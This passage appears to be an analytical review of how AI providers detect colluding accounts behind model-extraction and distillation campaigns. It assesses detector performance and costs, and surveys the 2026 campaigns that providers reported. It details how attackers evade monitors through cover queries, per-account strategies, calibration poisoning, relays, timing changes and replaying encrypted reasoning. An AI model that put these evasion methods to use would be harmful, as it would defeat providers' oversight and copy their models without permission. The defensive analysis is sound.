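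The experiment relied on thresholds that are not available in deployment and on knowing the size of the campaign. A list with a high recovery rate can also include honest users. If the 50 added accounts were all new, at least 15 of them must have been honest, because only 35 colluders remained to be found.

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a follow-up study, expands a list of known colluders using only the times at which requests arrive and answers finish. The method relies on timing patterns created by the program that shares work among the accounts. Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request through another account. At most eight accounts are then busy at once, so when the known colluders are busy, the group's other accounts tend to be idle. A new request may also start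 on one account just after an answer ends on another.

Khilar planted simulated campaigns in three hours of real traffic from a public AI platform, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. Starting from 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.94–1.00 within 20 minutes. This held for several ways of sharing the work, including random assignment. In another test, against agents that kept one account for a whole task, the AUC was 0.5, no better than chance. Delays of up to two seconds between requests can also weaken the signal considerably.

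Even a detector with a high AUC can rank many honest accounts above a colluder when the provider is large. At an AUC of 0.95, the average colluder ranks below 5% of the honest accounts, which is about 150 accounts out of 3,000 but 5,000 out of 100,000.

Timing also cannot distinguish a campaign from a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts. Khilar included such a company as a control, and given some of that company's accounts, the method found the rest with an AUC of at least 0.95. In the real traffic, Khilar also found groups of 46 and 56 accounts with almost identical numbers of requests, but could not tell who ran them or why. The result therefore depends heavily on the accounts the provider starts with. If one of them belongs to an honest company, the method may flag the company's other accounts too.

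## How colluders can adapt, and what it costs them

Most of the attackers in these tests did nothing to avoid detection. A real attacker who starts losing accounts will probably change tactics. Each change weakens a particular statistic, but most have a drawback for the attacker, such as extra queries, lost time or a worse copy of the model.

### The price of cover queries

Yao and colleagues estimated how many cover queries a lone attacker needs to evade FDINet's classifier. They assumed the attacker knows the alarm threshold, and added ordinary images to batches of 50 queries until the classifier classified the batches as benign. An attacker making 50,000 extraction queries needed between 75,025 and 240,634 cover queries, depending on the dataset and the attack.

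The paper lists the resulting overhead as +250% to +581%, but this overstates the increase because the percentages are total traffic relative to the original 50,000 queries. The extra traffic ranges from 150%, for a total of 125,025 queries, to 481%. The attacker therefore sends 2.5 to 5.8 queries for each useful answer. At those ratios, the image-analysis model that Orekondy and colleagues copied for $30 would have cost $75 to $174 to copy, which would deter almost no one who wanted it.

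The price depends on how far attack scores lie above the threshold. Suppose the classifier gives the extraction label to a fraction $a$ of attack queries and a fraction $b$ of ordinary ones, and the alarm threshold is $\tau$. To bring the average score down to the threshold, the attacker must send

$$\frac{a-b}{\tau-b}$$

queries in total for each attack query. On CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.47 and the average score of benign clients was at most 0.346. If the classifier labels every generated image as extraction, the formula gives 5.3, compared with the 4.3 that Yao and colleagues measured for DFME. A provider can raise the price by moving the threshold closer to the benign average, but this also causes more false alarms.

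These figures don't measure performance on the pairwise test, because the experiment involved only the classifier. If colluders reach the pairwise test, cover queries help them only when the accounts use different proportions. Suppose attack queries have a mean FDI one standard deviation above that of ordinary queries. If cover queries make up 60% of one colluder's traffic and 70% of another's, their means differ by 0.1 standard deviations. With 50,000 queries each, $t$ is about 16, so FDINet does not flag them as colluding. If both use the same proportion, their means stay equal.

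Evading some detectors takes more accounts rather than more queries. Khilar cites an estimate that evading SEAT takes 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. Pooling offers less protection, since when Schwarzer and colleagues made cover queries 99% of the traffic, the pooled version of PRADA had a precision of only 1%.

### Size and direction

Khilar tested cover queries against the three group detectors by replacing half of each colluder's mathematics prompts with prompts from real users. On the 17 untouched weeks, the plain-matrix version and the version that scores up to 20 eigenvectors caught none of these campaigns. The hollowed version caught 50–57% of them in the smaller windows with the MiniLM encoder, 89% with E5-small-v2, and 96% in whole weekly populations. Its false-alarm rate was 0.3–1.9%.

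In the earlier example with four clients, the two colluders had the fingerprints $(3,0,1)$ and $(3,1,0)$, where the first number reflects their shared interest in mathematics. If half of their queries are ordinary, that number falls to about 1.5. Their entry in the plain matrix then drops from 9 to 2.25, so other groups can easily outrank them. In the hollowed matrix, which divides by the lengths of the fingerprints, their entry drops only from 0.9 to 0.69. Each account deviates less from normal traffic, but the two still deviate in nearly the same direction.

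Scoring up to 20 eigenvectors failed for another reason. Its threshold must allow for the highest of up to 20 benign scores, and the diluted campaign's score no longer exceeded it. Khilar therefore recommends running this version alongside the hollowed one.

The hollowed version's success may not carry over to a large provider, because colluders made up more than a tenth of the accounts in all of these tests. When Khilar put 50 diluted colluders among 10,000 accounts, the hollowed version detected 3% of campaigns and the version with up to 20 eigenvectors detected 17%. Both results relied on thresholds that a provider could not have known in advance.

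### Queries chosen to look ordinary

An attacker can also select or alter extraction queries to look more like normal data. Yao and colleagues tested images altered to resemble the victim's training data in feature space. Against Knockoff on CIFAR-10, FDINet flagged 80% of batches of 50 unaltered queries and 90% of batches of 500. With altered images, it flagged 51% or 32%, depending on the network used to alter them. Yao and colleagues call this decrease "slight", although the detector missed about half or more of the batches. They did not report how well a surrogate learned from the altered images, so the effect of this evasion on extraction is unknown.

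Liu and colleagues measured what colluders gain and lose by adapting a text attack on a film-review classifier. They compared the original attack with two variants weighted towards queries closer to ordinary traffic. One penalised queries that increased the MMD, and the other gave priority to queries near the region the detector accepts as benign.

| Attack | Windows flagged at a 5% attack share | Student's accuracy | Agreement with victim |
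|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| MMD penalty | 70% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Near the benign region | 78% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

At attack shares of 10% or more, the detector flagged every window for all three variants. The variants also reduced the accuracy above chance of the student, the attacker's copy of the classifier, by about a third. Chance here is about 50%, the accuracy of guessing whether a review is positive or negative.

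Neither variant seems to protect colluders enough to justify what they give up. Even the better one has only a 30% chance of escaping detection in any one window, so if windows were independent, the provider would still detect it within three windows 97% of the time. However, the comparison covers only one attack on one task. If each detection rate comes from 50 windows, as in the study's main tests, 84% and 78% differ by only three windows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who paraphrases queries or has a larger pool of them might do better.

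### A different strategy for each client

FDINet's pairwise test assumes that colluding clients use similar strategies to select their queries, which is how Yao and colleagues define collusion, but an attacker can break that assumption. The test could apparently distinguish most of the six attacks from one another, so if one party ran DFME from one account and JBA from another, it would probably not flag the two accounts as colluding.

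An equivalence test or MMD would have the same weakness, because no margin can single out colluders who differ from one another as much as unrelated customers do.

Extraction does not require the clients to be similar, because the surrogate trains on all the answers they collect. If a campaign covers ten subjects, the attacker could give each account a mixture of all ten or only one, and the combined training set would be the same. Unlike adding cover queries, assigning one subject to each account does not increase the total number of queries.

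Varying the query strategy across accounts only partly hides collusion. If 400 accounts share ten strategies equally, 40 accounts use each strategy. The accounts still form 7,800 similar pairs out of 79,800, so the provider could find ten groups instead of one. An attacker who wants no matches needs nearly as many distinct strategies as accounts, which is difficult if the goal is a single narrow skill. An account that asks about only one subject may also look more unusual by itself, though many honest customers' accounts look the same way. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have measured this trade-off for extraction.

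Uneven sharing can also cause group detectors to miss most of the colluders. In one of Khilar's tests, five of the 50 colluders sent the most distinctive prompts. The plain-matrix version detected 92% of these campaigns but flagged only those five accounts. Suspending them would barely have slowed a campaign. The hollowed version, which gives every account's fingerprint the same length, flagged about half of the other 45.

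### Contaminated calibration data

All the group detectors learn what is normal from past traffic. If an attack begins slowly enough, some of its queries enter that history before anyone notices them.

Khilar tested campaigns that grew steadily over the eight weeks before the test week. At full volume, the hollowed version caught 32% of these, compared with 98% of campaigns that began abruptly. The detection rate fell from 89% to zero for the version with up to 20 eigenvectors, and from 80% to 2% for the plain-matrix version when its threshold came from all earlier weeks.

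A longer history offers little protection, because a campaign that supplies slightly more than 1% of the past windows can raise a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate. If all eight weeks had high scores, the provider would need about 800 weeks of history, or 15 years, to keep them below 1% of it.

Increasing query volume gradually mainly delays the attacker. An attacker who goes steadily from zero to full volume over eight weeks loses about four weeks' worth of full-volume queries, but can still train on the answers collected during the increase.

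Liu and colleagues studied contamination more directly by adding attack queries to the reference data for their MMD detector and recalculating its threshold. The table shows the percentage of windows the detector flagged.

| Attack share in reference data | Ordinary windows | Windows with 5% attack queries | Windows with 10% attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
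| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

The results look erratic, but they follow a simple rule. If a fraction $\rho$ of the window and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the reference data come from the attack, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{window},\text{reference})=(\rho-\varepsilon)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_a,P_b),$$

where $P_a$ and $P_b$ are again the attack and benign distributions. Only the difference between the two shares matters. With 5% contamination, a window with 5% attack queries matches the reference and escapes. Ordinary windows and windows with 10% attack queries both differ from the reference by five percentage points, and the detector flags them about equally often.

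A provider would probably notice if its detector flagged 63% of ordinary windows. But it would raise almost no alarms while a campaign continued at a steady 5% of traffic. The frequent false alarms would begin when the campaign stopped. Khilar's detectors would give even less warning, because contamination raises their thresholds and so should reduce false alarms.

Attack queries must make up at least about 1% of Liu and colleagues' reference data to shift it noticeably, which means a great many queries at a large provider. Colluders can raise Khilar's thresholds with far fewer queries if their accounts form the highest-scoring group in enough past weeks.

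Both studies recommend keeping some trusted reference data that new traffic cannot change. Khilar tried this on the development weeks, where the plain-matrix version had caught 95% of abrupt campaigns and 12% of gradual ones. With a reference fixed from early weeks, it caught 44% of gradual campaigns, but its false-alarm rate was 5.2%. Fixed data become outdated as customers' interests change. Khilar also tracked the growing difference between scores based on fixed and recent data, but this caught only 3% of gradual campaigns.

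The provider can also run an experiment that does not rely on past traffic. It slows a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether activity on other accounts rises in response. Because the weeks are random, the provider can calculate how often such a pattern would arise by chance, whatever else is happening in its traffic. In Khilar's simulations, where the provider had flagged about half of the colluders, this test detected every campaign that moved the delayed work to other accounts. Campaigns that dropped the work instead lost 40% of their throughput.

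The test took twelve weeks and would slow some honest customers. It also gave a positive result for 82–98% of simulated honest teams that moved work between their own accounts in the same way.

### What the evader still learns

An attacker who avoids detection but collects useless answers gains little. To measure how useful each campaign's data would be, Khilar fine-tuned small language models on the prompts and answers the campaign would have collected, then tested the models on GSM8K.

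How much evasion reduced the student model's gain depended on whether the model already had the skill. A model with 500 million parameters gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 mathematics prompts and no more from 900. It apparently could already do the mathematics and was learning how to format its answers. Making half of the prompts ordinary ones to evade detection did not reduce its gain.

SmolLM2-360M initially solved 3.5% of the problems. Its accuracy rose by 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 mathematics prompts, 10.4 with 3,000 and 15.9 with 10,000. The table compares campaigns of 3,000 queries with the detection rate of the hollowed version.

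| Campaign | Detected per week | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | 100% | 10.4 |
| The same, with half ordinary prompts | 50–96% | 7.6 |
| Generated problems rewritten in users' style | no better than false alarms | 4.4 |
| Real prompts, half of them about mathematics | up to 4% | 2.2 |

This student learned nothing from cover queries, so a diluted campaign improved it about as much as an undisguised campaign half the size. The campaigns that escaped every detector kept at most 42% of the gain, or 4.4 points out of 10.4. They lacked enough prompts that were both useful and similar to those of real users. A language model rewrote 5,000 problems in the style of user messages, but only 395 passed a classifier trained to tell them from real ones. After Khilar adjusted the selection to match real prompts, it was equivalent to about 151 distinct examples.

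The 42% figure comes from only one 360-million-parameter student, one benchmark and two random seeds, with answers from datasets instead of a live victim model. The benchmark had 400 problems, so 4.4 points is about 18 problems, and the gap between the two evasive campaigns is about nine. The model that rewrote the prompts had only 1.5 billion parameters, and Khilar notes that a frontier model might write much more convincing rewrites. The provider could improve too, since the classifier recognised most of the rewrites but Khilar never used it as a detector.

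Theory sets a much lower limit for an attacker facing an ideal monitor. Suppose a fraction $p$ of ordinary queries are useful to the attacker, and the monitor knows which accounts to watch but not whether they are colluding. Over $n$ queries, the attacker can add only about

$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

useful queries to the $pn$ that ordinary users would have sent anyway, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate. In WildChat, $p$ was 1.48% for mathematics. Over twelve weeks of 1,640 queries, this allows about 51 extra mathematics prompts on top of about 291. The real detectors missed a campaign in which half of all prompts were about mathematics, so they were far from this ideal.

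An early alarm limits how much more the student can learn, but it does not undo what the student has already learned. Khilar estimates that in an undisguised campaign of 1,640 queries a week, the student had gained 8.8 points by the end of the first week, when a weekly monitor would typically raise its first alarm. When half the prompts were ordinary, the hollowed version also typically raised its first alarm in week one on the untouched weeks, by which time the student had gained 5.6 points.

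### Why relays escape the cost

A relay is a service that forwards real users' requests and keeps the answers for training. Its prompts already look like those of users, so it does not need cover queries, and its customers may even pay for the traffic. Providers have reported relays, but Khilar did not simulate one, so this argument is theoretical.

If a relay's accounts send queries with exactly the same joint distribution as ordinary accounts, a week with the relay looks statistically the same as a week without it. In the earlier bound, $P\leq\alpha/\pi$, this means $\pi=1$, because honest lookalikes are present every week. Any monitor that uses only queries and has a 1% false-alarm rate can therefore detect the relay in at most 1% of weeks.

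Real relays may not meet this condition. If a relay mixes many customers' requests in each account, the account may cover a wider range of subjects than one person would. Khilar found a hint of this in simulated accounts that sent random prompts from many users. The hollowed version ranked windows containing these accounts above ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.88, but caught none of them at the thresholds a provider would use. A relay that forwards only valuable requests would also have a different mix of subjects from ordinary traffic.

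Some relayed requests are also less useful than others. If 1.48% of requests are about mathematics, as in WildChat, a relay would have to forward about 200,000 requests to collect 3,000 on the subject. In Khilar's tests, the student gained 2.2 points when 1,500 real mathematics prompts made up half of a campaign, and 7.6 points when 1,500 generated problems did, probably because the generated problems resembled the benchmark more closely. However, ordinary users' requests may be the right training data for an attacker who wants a broad copy of a chatbot.

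To detect a relay that matches ordinary users, a provider has to measure something besides the content of its queries. Timing is one possibility, and hiding it can slow the attacker down. In Khilar's later study of request timing, adding random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide a program that rotated through its accounts, but tying each worker to a single account did. This did not reduce throughput when the provider's usage limits were loose. When the limits were tight and few requests could run at once, the attacker kept only 55–61% of the original throughput. Timing tests can also miss a relay that sends requests at a steady rate without waiting for earlier answers.

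## How providers have linked accounts in reported campaigns

Providers usually know more about an account than the text of its queries. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported large distillation campaigns against their language models and described some of the evidence linking the accounts. The figures come from the companies, and no independent researcher seems to have checked them against the logs.

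### The campaigns

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of accounts. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

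Many campaigns targeted the reasoning steps a model generates before its answer. These steps can contain useful training material that the answer leaves out. Also in February, Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini models output their reasoning, TechInformed reported. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using new methods to evade OpenAI's detection systems.

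In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of the "largest known distillation attack" on Claude, as Uren reported in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), put the campaign at over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The first pool alone had nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned it, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

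The September report also describes working relays. Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' requests for Kimi models to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected users of coding tools. Tests based only on queries are least able to detect relays like these.

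A company can collect a model's outputs without using colluding accounts. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. The users had ordinary reasons for their questions and did not know about one another, so even a perfect test for collusion would not flag them.

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts, beginning in the first week of July, to extract its models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said these attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

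A joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA described similar methods, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. It named six companies that had spread their activity over many accounts and several routes, including the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and proxy services. The companies switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. The software for this is easy to get. According to ASIS International, a House committee examined two public repositories of relay tools that people had copied and modified about 11,000 times. A provider that compares only the accounts on its own API would miss any part of a campaign that runs through a cloud platform.

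### Queries per account

In FDINet's test with 100 clients, each client sent 50,000 queries. The averages in the table come from dividing the companies' published totals. The last column uses the sample-size formula for equivalence tests to give the smallest margin, in standard deviations, at which a test of two accounts with equal means would have 80% power.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Smallest margin |
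|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February disclosure | not stated | over 16 million | about 24,000 | 670 | 0.16 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 1 day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 860 | 0.14 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 0.08 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 270 | 0.25 |
| Moonshot relay | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 0.55 |
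| OpenAI's July spike | 2 days | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 4 | over 2 |

The Moonshot relay sent about six requests a day through each account. At that rate, an account would need more than 24 years to reach 50,000 requests. With 56 queries per account, FDINet's pairwise rule would be nearly as unreliable as in the earlier example with 50. Khilar's simulations look much more realistic, because his colluders sent about 33 queries a week and the relay's accounts sent about 39.

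The Alibaba campaign, by contrast, did not depend on keeping each log too short to test, since an account that sends 860 requests a day passes PRADA's minimum of 100 in under three hours. The operators probably used thousands of accounts mainly to get around usage limits and to replace banned accounts. If about 5,000 accounts had sent all of the campaign's traffic, each would have averaged some 30,000 exchanges, not far below FDINet's 50,000. The second pool, whose size Anthropic did not give, makes the true average lower.

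Averages can also hide large differences within a campaign. In the February case, Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of more than 3,400 per account and about five times the average for all three companies. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days as the 770,609 exchanges in the table. If the same 273 accounts sent all of them, the average would be about 11,000 per account.

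The counts are not fully comparable either. OpenAI's 16,000 includes only requests that matched the extraction pattern, and the same users may have sent many other requests. A proxy account may also carry several customers' traffic. Its log would then contain more queries than the table shows, but the extra queries would come from other people.

### What joined the accounts

Much of the evidence in Anthropic's reports comes from metadata, the information that accompanies a request, rather than from the prompts. In the February case, the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, which suggested that one operator was spreading the work among them. Anthropic also compared network addresses and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

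Identifying who controls a group of linked accounts takes more evidence than linking them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists attribution as a separate step, which its investigators take only where the evidence allows. In the DeepSeek campaign, they used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers. In the Moonshot campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax partly by comparing the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

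The prompts were also evidence. In one example from Anthropic, the prompt asks for an expert data analyst who explains the reasoning in full. Any customer might send this once, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. Alibaba's software added the same prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning between text tags. A provider that has found such a prompt can search for it in other accounts' logs. This is far simpler than testing whether two distributions are equal, and it works even if an account has sent only one query.

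An attacker can evade a text search by changing the text. One company, which Anthropic does not name, sent over 12,000 test requests that each tried a different way to extract Claude's reasoning, so no single phrase would have connected them all. Most of the requests failed, and the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

OpenAI also used related prompt patterns to expand its investigation from the July spike to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. But OpenAI said it was unclear whether one actor was behind all of them. It attributed only a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot, and did not say how many users the core cluster contained.

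This caution makes sense because separate groups can use the same extraction technique. Tom's Hardware reports that independent security researchers tested a related attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, then told the companies about it. A rule that grouped users only by the type of request could have put these researchers in the same cluster as the attackers, and the pairwise test has the same limitation.

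Metadata can also mislead, because accounts that share a payment card or network address may have only a supplier in common. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate case involving biological research, Anthropic traced one account's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The account belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Treating the account as one client would have combined all their queries, and linking it to the other accounts on those proxies would have added queries from more people.

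A provider has a stronger case when both kinds of evidence agree. Two accounts with the same payment card could be separate customers of one reseller, and two with the same unusual prompt could have copied it from the same website. Accounts that share both are more likely to be under common control, although a reseller could add the same prompt to all its customers' requests. The provider could use accounts it has confidently linked this way as the known colluders from which Khilar's methods search for the rest.

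As of late November 2026, no provider seems to have disclosed using a pairwise two-sample test. Anthropic mentions "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools that detect coordinated activity across many accounts, but does not explain how they work. They might compare queries statistically. Providers have good reason to keep the details secret, since attackers could use them to adjust their traffic. However, secrecy also prevents outsiders from estimating how often the tools link the wrong accounts.

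### Defences that do not depend on linking accounts

Both companies have also made their models' reasoning harder to extract. A provider may return encrypted reasoning to the customer's program, which can send it back with the next request. Attackers saved the encrypted reasoning, started a new conversation, and persuaded the model to write out the reasoning in readable text. OpenAI responded by closing a route that let someone replay another user's encrypted reasoning. Such restrictions can protect the reasoning even if the provider doesn't know which accounts are working together.

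In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. It called this "early evidence". The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three measures behind the claim:

- limits on moving reasoning data between accounts
- a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts
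- bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries, aimed at persistent abusers

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic also said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text that make up the reasoning. This appears to be the same claim in another form, since a tenfold reduction is 90% and a hundredfold reduction is 99%. If so, the figure covers only reasoning, and a campaign that saved only Claude's final answers could continue without affecting it.

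Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers switched to methods it does not detect, measured extraction would fall by more than actual extraction. The actual reduction could still be large, because blocking the replay of encrypted reasoning removes a method that several companies had used. But outsiders cannot check its size without knowing how Anthropic measured extraction before and after the change.

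Some attackers may have switched to other providers. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites a report by the news site The Information, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's models. If those sources are right, a 90% reduction at one provider would overstate the reduction across the industry.

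OpenAI published test results for its new safeguards in November. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These tests measure the safeguards' effect more directly than a fall in observed harvesting does, because OpenAI knew about every attack it launched, but the results apply only to attacks like those tested.

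A student model can also learn from the output that users normally see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI trained one student on a teacher's exact reasoning and another on this visible output, including summaries of the reasoning. After initial training, the first student usually did better on cybersecurity tasks. After further training, the first student did better only with the largest computing budget tested, and the second did better with smaller budgets. Protecting the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective in some conditions, but providers still have a reason to find accounts that collect ordinary answers.

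### Replies and outside doubts

In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The denial predated Anthropic's report about the relay and OpenAI's report about the July campaign, so it was not a response to their specific claims about accounts. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October post.

Journalists have questioned how much the companies have proved. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI did not specify how often the extraction worked or which models the operators had targeted. The late-October allegations about GPT-6 Astra have even less support. According to IBTimes UK, nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data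 to support them, and similar outputs alone cannot show that one model learned from another. OKDIARIO reports that in November OpenAI attributed some extraction attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, but an attempt to extract data does not prove that a company trained a particular model on it.

Anthropic's evidence is more specific, but readers still have to trust its account of the metadata. The company also has an interest in the outcome, since its February post argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for US export controls on advanced chips. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Both facts are reasons to want outside verification, though neither makes the linking evidence wrong.

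Even if a provider links the accounts correctly, the number of exchanges does not show how much a rival's model improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the two larger February campaigns could have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one training dataset for the open model Olmo 3. But it calls quantity a crude measure, because adding a teacher's outputs to a training process is difficult and sometimes makes the student worse.

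### When a provider links the wrong customers

Anthropic tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time. This makes it harder for a campaign to continue through its remaining accounts, but it also means that one false link could cut off a legitimate team's entire access. For example, a company that evaluates models with a fixed prompt from ten accounts has the same shared payment method, coordinated timing and repetitive queries as a small campaign.

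A correctly linked account can also belong to an innocent customer. Proxy services use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so the campaign's queries come from the victim's account. The provider needs to stop that traffic, but cancelling the key and contacting the owner would do less harm than banning the company.

Anthropic says the classifier behind its October claim has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It is unclear from the press reports whether this is a share of requests or of accounts. If it is a share of requests, a customer who sends 1,000 ordinary requests a day could have up to about one wrongly flagged each day. If it is a share of accounts, a provider with 100,000 honest accounts could wrongly flag up to 100 of them. The rate applies only to detecting extraction, so a provider would have to measure separately how often it links unrelated accounts.

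OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to Asianet Newsable. If 1% of 10,000 actions were mistaken, they would affect 100 accounts a week. Both companies also share technical indicators with other providers, so a customer whose address or payment details are shared by mistake might have trouble elsewhere too. The number of actions a provider later reverses would be a better measure of its accuracy than the number of bans.

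Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. A legitimate customer flagged by mistake may be able to resolve the problem quickly, but has to provide more personal information. A check could also stop an honest person who does not realise that their reseller is unauthorised.

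Relays create a more unusual privacy problem, because the provider can end up examining conversations from people who never chose to deal with it. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, but their requests went to Anthropic. According to the September report, those requests included surveillance data about one person, internal company code and working login credentials. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations to Claude, and these contained the names and contact details of hundreds of people. Anthropic could describe this material only because it had examined the conversations.

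Linking accounts by metadata requires less reading of private conversations, but payment records and network addresses are also personal data. Numerical fingerprints such as embeddings could narrow the list of suspicious accounts before an investigator opens any conversation. To compute these fingerprints, the provider would still have to process every customer's queries and decide how long to keep the results. Khilar's monitor, for example, requires some record of what innocent customers asked in earlier weeks.
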